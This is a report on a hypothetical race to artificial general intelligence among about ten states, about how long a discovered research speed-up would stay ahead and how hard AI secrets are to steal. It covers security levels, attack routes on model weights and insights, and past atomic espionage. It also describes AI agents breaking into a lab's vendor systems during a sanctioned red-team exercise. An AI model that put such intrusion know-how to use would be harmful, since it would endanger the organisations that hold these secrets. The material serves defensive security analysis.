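# A race to artificial general intelligence among about ten states, and what happens when one makes a decisive discovery

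## Ten states and one discovery

A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a competition among states, and among the companies inside them, to be the first to build AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including AI research. Discussions of such a race usually focus on the United States and China. This report considers a race in which about ten states are close to the goal and one makes a discovery that could put it far ahead. The other nine want the discovery but cannot easily steal it. Each has to decide whether to copy, wait, buy, fight or negotiate, while guessing what the other eight will do. This scenario is hypothetical, though parts of it already exist.

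A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI. A state's lead over a rival is the time the rival would need to reach the leader's current capability, so a leader has a different lead over each follower. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others by any route: publication, trade, staff changing jobs, imitation, theft or independent discovery.

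A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than a lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes a test that is easier to apply. A state has such an advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, could keep developing its own meanwhile, and has leaders who might plausibly choose to do this. The last condition rules out options no government would ever take. It also rules out a weapon that leaves its victims able and willing to strike back with nuclear missiles, because the threat of retaliation would deter its use.

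### The example

Ten states, A to J, are racing to build artificial general intelligence. At the start, A and B are level, J is twelve months behind them, and the other seven are somewhere in between. Researchers in A then discover a method that makes A's AI research run four times as fast. The discovery doesn't immediately give A more chips, soldiers or money.

If the factor of four holds steady, A makes four months of progress at the old pace every month while each follower makes one, so A's lead over every follower grows by three months per month. After t months, a lead that began at L months has grown to L + 3t. If a follower then gets the method and can use it as well as A does, it moves at A's speed and the distance between them stays the same. The time the follower needs to cover that distance drops to a quarter, (L + 3t)/4.

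| Months since the discovery | A's lead over B, without the method | A's lead over J, without the method | A's lead over B, once B has the method | A's lead over J, once J has the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 12 months | 0 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 24 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 36 months | 48 months | 9 months | 12 months |

If J gets the method after a year, it is twelve months behind A, as it was at the start. B was level with A, and the same delay leaves it nine months behind. B cannot recover that time unless A slows down or B finds something better.

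Assuming a constant factor is a simplification. Research may get harder as the easy ideas run out, which would shrink the gap by itself, or each advance may speed up the next, which could raise the factor from four to eight. A three-year research lead is also not the same as power over other states. Pimpale's list of objections includes the points that a new weapon may need large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments, however clever its designer, and that armed forces may struggle to fit it into what they already have.

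### What the ten can do

A has five options. It can hoard the method, using it but keeping how it works secret. It can sell foreigners access to the resulting models over a network while keeping the weights at home. It can share the method itself. It can use its lead to pursue dominance until it can dictate terms. Or it can bargain, offering some restraint or a share of the gains in return for the others' promise to leave it alone.

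These options overlap. In one scenario from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how such a contest might end, rivals discover a state's advanced project. The state offers them token concessions and uses the months it gains to finish the work. From the outside, this looks like bargaining until the end. Access is also unreliable. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access. It later lifted the restriction, but buyers had learned that a government could order their supply cut off.

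A follower has six options. It can steal the method or reinvent it. It can buy access and try to make that access hard to withdraw. Forethought, a research organization, suggests hosting data centers for the leading companies in return for guaranteed service, using AI so widely that a cut-off would badly hurt the seller, and buying shares in the companies. It can join A as a junior partner. Chatham House, the London think tank, lists speed and stability among the advantages of such an alignment, but the junior partner has little room for maneuver if the senior partner's priorities shift, and may have to adopt its standards and regulations. It can attack, by means ranging from hacking a data center to bombing one. Or it can make an agreement with A or with other followers.

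### How far December 2026 is from ten

The United States and China lead, and the United States is well ahead of China in compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute was 78%, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report on Epoch's figures. Even so, Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that China's best models trail the American ones by only "several months or more". Poleg, in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the compute behind the frontier models (the most capable of their time) in Epoch's database of notable models.

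That leaves about 18% of the compute for everybody else. If eight states split all of it evenly, each would have a little over 2%. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for AI, reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a state that bought nothing for a year would lose more than two thirds of its share.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Beyond self-reliance* (2026), more than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, and a handful have funded their own compute. A comparison by the South Korean technology reporter 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* covers most of the serious programs outside the two leaders.

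South Korea is the most explicit about wanting to be third. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reported that the government started a national model project in June 2025 and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It picked five teams, and three were left by August 2026, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. By the end of September officials were reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. The plan in October was to name two finalists in February and to open a separate frontier program in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, but Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, found it unclear how the two efforts would divide the work. South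 Korea therefore lacks a settled plan, and it also lacks money on the American scale. The science ministry's whole AI budget for 2027 is 9.4 trillion won, roughly a hundredth of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

Japan is short of model-building experience as well as chips. Its startup Sakana AI used to combine foreign models or adapt them to Japanese needs, and is only now developing a model, Sawara, with its own technology from the early stages of training. Epoch AI found that Japan, France and Germany, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025. France does have a capable model developer, Mistral AI. To address the shortage of computing power, Mistral agreed at a summit in Paris on December 2, 2026 to cooperate on large computing infrastructure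 with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and companies including Airbus, SAP and Siemens. If France ever becomes one of the ten states, it may be as part of a European bloc.

India's difficulty is that it has spread its effort across many projects instead of making one big push. By August 2026 its government had chosen 20 of 506 proposals, twelve for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. That approach may still serve a country of many languages well.

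The United Arab Emirates has its own model family, Falcon, and is building a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi, but it lacks control because its partners there include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report on the same pattern elsewhere, in which buyers gain a say over where the machines are located and which country's law applies, but still depend on American technology. Britain has a related problem because Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is owned by an American company. The British government's £500 million fund and £180 million procurement scheme support young domestic companies, but fall short of paying for a national frontier model.

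Canada belongs to the top group of seven in a 2026 ranking by the Boston Consulting Group. The ranking combines compute and model-building with regulation and readiness to spread AI through the economy, so a high rank is weak evidence that a country could train a frontier model. Singapore is in the same group, but the head of its economic development board's Korean office said in November that Singapore is not a suitable place to develop one. Israel and Russia are outside the group. Companies in both have trained their own language models, but nearly all frontier training compute is in two other countries, and neither Israel nor Russia has been at the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) states that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone.

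A state can be years from AGI and still own something the leader needs, which a count of models would miss. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Stanford HAI notes that the whole hardware supply depends on it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides that supply chain into 14 layers with 137 elements, and separates the positions that a country's companies hold from those on its own soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions, and one position is on Swiss soil. Vietnamese companies hold one, and four are on Vietnamese soil. Holding either kind of position does not mean that the government controls it. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* forecasts that the leading powers will keep depending on others for resources, while the gap in AI itself may widen.

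### What would bring ten states close

Cheaper training is the most direct way for a poorer state to gain ground. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) than xAI's Grok 4. It matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks because its developers selected and cleaned their data better, though this doesn't show that it matches Grok 4 overall. Rich states can also use methods that cut costs, so the poorer state gains ground only if extra spending brings the leaders smaller and smaller improvements.

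Open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download, would also help, because a state could start from a nearly current model without paying to train it. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and the cheap ones the "frontier premium". When it is small, many states are close to the frontier. But a state that relies on downloads stays close only while developers keep publishing their models, and they would withhold a discovery like A's.

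States could also concentrate the compute they have. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that capability depends on the compute inside a single project, and that national totals mislead because many companies and uses share them. It estimates that Google, which probably has the most chips of any American company, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. Compared with those shares, the 2% that each of eight states would get from an even split looks less hopeless. But the actual split is far from even, and much of the hardware abroad belongs to American firms. Epoch AI estimates that five of these firms held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The eight states could supply one serious project together much more easily than they could supply eight separate ones.

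### Whether the lead lasts

What A and the other nine states should do depends on how long A's lead will last, and people disagree about that. Many treat it as temporary, like most technological leads. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* assumes that the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads. Others expect the lead to compound. Their argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on until machines far surpassed people. On this view, A's method would help A find the next method, which would help it find the one after that.

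Much depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. Pimpale contrasts a takeoff lasting hours or weeks with one lasting months or years, and thinks that today's kind of AI, with its long training runs, points to the slower kind at best. If the ten states are spread over twelve months, a three-week takeoff would end before a state one month behind the leader had reached human level. In a three-year takeoff, all ten states would be advancing past human level at once, and secrets would have time to leak.

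The evidence so far is mixed on whether a lead compounds by itself. The gap in compute is widening. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Yet American and Chinese models are still only months apart. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, argues that the United States and other democracies could lock in a large lead by 2028, but only if governments tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. That condition suggests the lead would not compound without government action.

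The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI will repeat the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled ahead of the rest. That precedent fits the ten-state case badly because a whole group of countries pulled ahead then, whereas here one state would have to stay ahead of nine near-equals. If the lead is temporary, the followers have the method within months, and the upper rows of the table are the ones to plan for. If it compounds, A will already have replaced the method by the time a follower gets it a year later.

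## What makes a discovery hard to steal

How soon a follower catches up depends on which part of A's method it can obtain. A discovery in AI has layers, from the fact that something works to the chips it runs on, and a thief with one layer may be able to do very little without the others. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the techniques and know-how that improve AI "algorithmic insights". They consider insights harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but insights end up in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

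| Layer | Size | Who holds it | How it could leak | What a thief can do with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that it works | A sentence | Everyone on the project | Gossip, announcements, a sudden jump in results | Start looking, with more confidence |
| The central idea | A few lines to a few pages | A few researchers at first | A conversation, a screen in view, a former employee | Try to rebuild the method |
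| Code and training recipe | Up to tens of thousands of lines | Engineers, and the machines they work on | Break-ins, insiders, suppliers' software | Repeat the training, given similar chips and data |
| Weights | Often terabytes | Data centers and their administrators | Break-ins, insiders, stray copies | Run today's model |
| Tacit knowledge | No file at all | The team | Hiring | Avoid some mistakes |
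| Compute | Buildings full of machines | Governments and cloud companies | Purchase, rental, smuggling | Run whatever it already has |

### What each layer is worth

Just learning that a discovery exists helps rivals. Suppose B's researchers saw one chance in ten that any method could quadruple the speed of AI research. Once they learn that A has such a method, a search they had hesitated to fund becomes ten times as likely to succeed. They still don't know where to look, though a product sometimes reveals that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as an idea outsiders could easily notice and copy. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A's method speeds up work inside A's laboratories, so its rivals would have no product to take apart and would see only that A's models were improving suspiciously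 fast.

A stolen idea and its code are worth most to a state that is already strong. A state without enough chips, data and engineers can't use them, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it could still sell them to someone who can.

Limits on outgoing traffic can protect a model's weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which would take about 185 days to send through a connection limited to one megabit a second. The same limit does almost nothing to protect an idea, because a page of text would get through in a fraction of a second.

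Stolen weights give a thief the current model, which it can adapt to new tasks, but not the training data, the code or the record of failed experiments. In the running example, suppose J steals A's best model a year after the discovery and has the compute to run it. J catches up that day, but A's lead then grows by three months per month, as before, so after four months J is twelve months behind again.

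That calculation assumes that the stolen model doesn't speed up J's own research. Close to AGI this is a poor assumption, because a model that can do AI research can help build the next one. If A's method consists largely of such a model, J has stolen most of the method along with the weights, and its main remaining problem is compute. The weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, and A cannot take back a copied file. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists the theft of a powerful model's weights as one of three national emergencies for which the US government should prepare, and warns that such a theft could badly weaken the government's ability to respond.

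Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that documents don't contain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, wrote that people can know more than they can tell. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and the ones that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. In AI, tacit knowledge includes recognizing early that a training run is going wrong and knowing which promising results to distrust. A state trying to catch up usually has to hire people who already have this knowledge.

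This protection may be getting weaker as AI agents do more of the research, because some of what used to stay in people's heads goes into logs, instructions and in-house models, all of which a thief can copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's internal AI tools might show employees information they have no permission to see, and they recommend controls on using secret insights as training data.

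### A one-page idea and a method that needs huge compute

If A's discovery fits on a page, it can be easy to steal however important it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how much an insight matters and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

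Secrecy then depends on how many people know. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking the idea in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that ten people keep it secret for a year is about 90%. For a hundred people it is about 37%, and for five hundred it is less than 1%. The 1% is invented, and a spy agency would look for the weakest person instead of picking at random, but a secret is still harder to keep when more people know it. This makes it hard for A to protect a method that speeds up all of its research, because many of its researchers need to use it. A could let them use it as a tool without telling them how it works, if the method allows that.

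Good ideas can also make up for a shortage of chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models that competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this partly to better algorithms, including distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). The savings are easy to exaggerate because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

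Suppose the method needs a tenth of today's world AI compute, and B owns 2%. B could steal every document on the first day and still have only a fifth of the compute it needs. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and B keeps its share, B reaches the required amount after about 16 months. By then A's lead equals 48 months of progress at the old pace, or 12 months at A's new pace.

Better algorithms would shorten that wait. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain per year. If the compute needed for A's method fell at that rate, and B could use the improvements too, B would need between eight and nine months and would end up a little over six months behind at A's speed. B could also rent machines abroad or pool them with another follower. A need for compute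 can therefore delay B, perhaps considerably, even if all of A's secrets leak.

### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Roughly what the attacker can spend on one operation |
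|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

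A level 4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, but the definition of level 5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can stop most top-priority ones. A's discovery would surely be a top priority for the other nine states.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company that helped write the 2024 report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The 2026 study lists 44 for insights. It adds six because people can pass on an insight in ways they can't pass on a huge file, such as talking about it or leaving it on a screen. The twenty experts who advised on the study were most worried about human intelligence, meaning bribery, planted job candidates and employees who talk too much. They also judged that even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees. These ratings are expert opinion from a May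 2025 workshop, and AI agents have become much better at hacking since then.

As their main defense, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose splitting up the knowledge so that no single person or computer holds all of it. They illustrate this with an imaginary Dr. Chen, who prepares training data and wants to know how it affects a colleague's secret recipe. With no protection, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Dr. Chen's manager asks for a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a version without the secret parts, and software logs the transfer. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a security officer checks the answer before it is carried by hand on a storage device.

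Outsiders can only estimate how secure the leading laboratories are in 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says this information is "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker adds that some model weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this practice to decline. RAND's benchmark for level 2 requires weights to stay on servers, so a laboratory that allows such copies does not fully meet level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more optimistic about the protection of insights. They think most frontier developers may already have the measures for levels 1 and 2, and could probably begin on level 3 now.

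Level 5 is still largely a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out its requirements, is a first revision. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, list a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights among the things still to be designed and built. They argue that attacks by states exceed what any one company can handle, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that market forces alone won't close the gap. Several people behind the agenda work for companies that sell AI security, which they disclose, and Sella Nevo is an author of the 2024 levels, the 2026 study and the agenda, so the agreement among these sources is not independent confirmation. Still, a fair guess is that the leading laboratories are somewhere around level 2 or 3.

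A could not fix this after making its discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the buildings, staff vetting and separate supply chains of level 5 to take years, partly because the work may need government help. So A would go through the months that matter most with whatever security it had when it made the discovery.

### Two incidents in October 2026

Cathedral is a security startup founded by four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a defunct US cost-cutting body. It used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems, under a program in which the company invites outsiders to do so. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got into sales, personnel and IT systems through ordinary business software from other vendors. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details,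 meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models on the workplace chat service Slack.

Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into a limited set of systems, but says it never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also says that its monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security danger and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral answers that it kept its access to data to the minimum.

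Each side has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Washington Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s story, Stamos thought that Cathedral had found a serious problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

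Anthropic's strongest point is that the weights were out of reach. Securing the weights would do little to protect a discovery that fits on a page, because staff discuss such ideas in meetings and chat messages. The messages Cathedral reached were in the kind of place where staff might share a technical secret, though no public evidence shows that they contained one.

The OpenAI case involved an employee inside the building. On September 30, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on October 9. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but the company then installed one, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device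 found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence of plans to place more devices, according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). It is unclear whether a government was involved. Prosecutors pointed to the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said the Saudi government had originally paid for one-way tickets home for the engineer's wife and child. The defense said the wife left because of a visa problem.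 A judge first ordered the engineer held as a flight risk, but the engineer was out on bond by November 25, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

If the accusation is true, a microphone was a sensible choice, because it can pick up an idea, or the news that a rival has one, even though it can't copy two terabytes of weights.

### Whether AI helps the thief or the defender

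RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents can reduce the time an attack takes. Cathedral says its agents got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, while RAND assumes that even an amateur has several days. But Cathedral had raised $160 million from investors, Yildirim reports, so a lone hacker with similar tools might well need longer.

Real attackers are using these tools as well. In November 2025 Anthropic concluded that AI agents could do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, including sifting through large amounts of stolen data (Smith, 2025). Sifting matters for stealing insights because a thief may have a million stolen messages and need the ten that explain the method. Yildirim describes a more recent campaign in which a hacker with AI agents targeted over 1,200 business websites and broke into more than 100. Attackers can accept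 a success rate of about one in twelve when each attempt takes little effort.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. OpenAI used its own to work out where the hidden recorder came from and who had planted it. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier AI could soon speed up both attack and defense. The leader can also search its own code with better models than its rivals have, and repair the flaws it finds before they can exploit them. Anthropic says its own software held out for several days, while the agents got in through other vendors' software.

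On this evidence, AI currently helps the thief more wherever a laboratory depends on software that it can't inspect or repair quickly. AI may help A more on systems A wrote itself. Better software does little to stop an employee who decides to leak the discovery.

### What secrecy costs

Strict secrecy slows the work it protects. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for limits on foreign travel, reviews of social media posts, reports on personal relationships and exit screening. Level 5 adds a ban on remote work and possibly on-site housing. The experts they consulted didn't dispute that this would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it. Those with an intelligence background were keener on shielded, soundproof rooms than some of those from ordinary cybersecurity.

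Suppose that, in the example, the strictest measures cut A's speed-up from fourfold to threefold, so that its lead over B grows by two months each month instead of three. Without the measures, the method leaks after four months, when A has a lead of twelve months, measured at the old pace. With them, A needs six months to build the same lead. The measures therefore increase A's lead only if they keep the method secret for more than six months.

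Secrecy also leaves A with fewer collaborators. Security vetting would probably shut out many foreign researchers, and every ally or supplier that A brings in adds more people who know the secret. Some of A's own staff may prefer to work where they can publish and travel. If they leave, they take their tacit knowledge with them.

Rivals can also infer a discovery from the secrecy around it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Followers could draw a similar conclusion if A's best researchers stopped appearing at conferences, or if A began building shielded laboratories with bedrooms. A could hide the moment of discovery by keeping the same strict rules all the time, but it would then bear the burdens of secrecy even when it had nothing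 to hide.

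## What past thefts of decisive inventions show

Soviet intelligence already knew about Western interest in an atomic bomb when Flyorov wrote to Stalin in 1942. A US Department of Energy history dates the first report to September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the organization that ran the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. Over the next four years Soviet spies sent home most of the information needed to copy the bomb, but even after such a thorough theft, the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949.

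### What the spies obtained

Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) reconstructs what leaked and when. The September 1941 document came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister with access to secret files. It summarized the work of MAUD, a British committee that had judged a bomb feasible that July. Britain had also sent the full report to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Moscow therefore had the British results about as early as American physicists did, perhaps slightly earlier.

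The Soviet Union obtained two more secrets in March 1943. One was that a nuclear reactor can run on natural uranium. Soviet physicists had concluded in 1940 that it could not, because they had only considered mixing the uranium evenly with the material that slows down neutrons. Reactors therefore seemed impractical, since enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the rare form uranium-235, was so expensive. Once the physicists heard that the Americans and British were working on reactors without enriched uranium, they tried other layouts and almost immediately discovered for themselves that lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice would work.

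The other secret was that such a reactor makes plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, whereas separating the two forms of uranium took up about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. In 1945 the spies also passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which uses shaped explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, a technique called implosion.

| What the Soviets learned | When the Americans or British had it | When it reached the Soviets | Interval |
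|---|---|---|---|
| The MAUD findings | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Reactors can run on natural uranium | Late 1942, when one first did | March 1943 | About 3 months |
| Reactors make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb | May 1940 in theory, early 1941 in the laboratory | March 1943 | 34 months from the theory, about 2 years from the laboratory |
| The implosion bomb in great detail | July 1945, when it was first tested | October 1945 | 3 months |

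The dates come from Ord, and some are disputed. Other historians say that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, passed on his detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, a month before the test.

One Soviet estimate after the war put the stolen material at 10,000 typed pages in total. Historians often say that this material saved the Soviet program one to two years. The two-year figure rests mainly on the plutonium route, which the Soviets learned in March 1943 and would otherwise have read about in August 1945, when the US government published a report on the project. But American, German and British scientists had each worked out the plutonium idea independently within about a year of one another. Soviet physicists might well have done the same before August 1945, so the lower estimate seems safer.

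### Why the bomb still took until 1949

In 1943, when it already knew about the plutonium route, the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak a year later. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival against Germany, and its leaders felt little urgency about a weapon that might never work. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), describing research by the historian David Holloway, reports that they still felt little urgency shortly before the first American test. According to one KGB officer, the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria had doubts about the intelligence.

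Soviet secrecy also wasted some of the stolen material. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, could not tell other physicists that he was reading American and British documents, so he proposed promising lines of research at meetings and let his colleagues redo the work.

The Soviets were also short of uranium. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 they had a couple of tonnes. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. That may be as much time as all the spying saved, by the low estimate. Later supplies came from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and mines in Central Asia worked by prisoners, according to The New York Review of Books.

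Stalin ordered a crash program after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, and Kurchatov could have anything he asked for. The bomb still took four years. The Americans, with no design to copy, had taken three once they were fully committed. Their budget helps explain why the stolen design didn't help the Soviets more. Los Alamos and all other research and development made up 8% of the cost, and most of the rest went on plants and materials, which spies could not steal. Good physicists were scarcer than that percentage suggests, but the Soviet Union had them. It was held back by a lack of uranium and factories, much as a shortage of compute would hold back a follower that had stolen A's method.

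### Leaks that needed no spy

The most valuable secret about the bomb may have been that it could be built at reasonable cost. Early estimates of how much uranium it needed varied widely. In 1939 a French physicist calculated that a bare sphere of uranium-235 would need to weigh 44 tons to explode. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, put it at "a pound or two". MAUD then estimated the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Ord compares a government facing this uncertainty to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays and only the winner gets anything, because it might spend a fortune and still have no bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima showed publicly that such spending could produce a bomb, and no security rule could have prevented that. A would face the same problem as soon as it used its method for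 something its rivals could see.

The United States published the Smyth Report on August 12, 1945 to try to control leaks about the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew that its scientists would soon leave for universities and talk about their work. The report included a good deal about reactors and uranium separation but left out implosion. This made clear to scientists what they could discuss and what could send them to prison.

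One sentence in the first version mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and slow or stop it. The censors cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the sentence mattered. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the deleted sentence appears word for word in the Russian translation, even though the translators said they had worked mainly from the later edition.

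But publication does not always spread an idea. In 1940 Soviet physicists published accurate measurements showing that graphite slows neutrons well. German physicists had measured this incorrectly, and seem never to have noticed the correction in a leading American journal. They relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. A reader had to know what to look for and find it among thousands of other papers. AI agents that can read every paper in a field probably make it much rarer for a rival to miss a published result.

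The leading state also knew little about what had been stolen from it. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb to head off an arms race. Winston Churchill rejected the proposal, but the secret was already leaking. According to the historians Klehr and Haynes in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos until 1995. Decoded cables released that year identified a third, and Klehr and Haynes have since traced a fourth, Oscar Seborer.

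American intelligence was no better at judging how close the Soviets were to a bomb. On August 24, 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the Soviets tested their first bomb five days later. Even children near Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow knew about the project. When a physicist got lost on a first visit there, one of them gave directions to the fence behind which people were "making the atomic bomb".

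### Lags across five states

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. It did not attack the Soviet Union, and its Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed. Three other states built bombs over the following fifteen years. The table gives Ord's dates for three weapons, with years behind the United States in brackets: the fission bomb, the far more powerful fusion bomb, and the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

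| State | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb | ICBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 1959 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 (4) | 1953 (1) | 1960 (1) |
| Britain | 1952 (7) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (9) |
| France | 1960 (15) | 1968 (16) | 1985 (26) |
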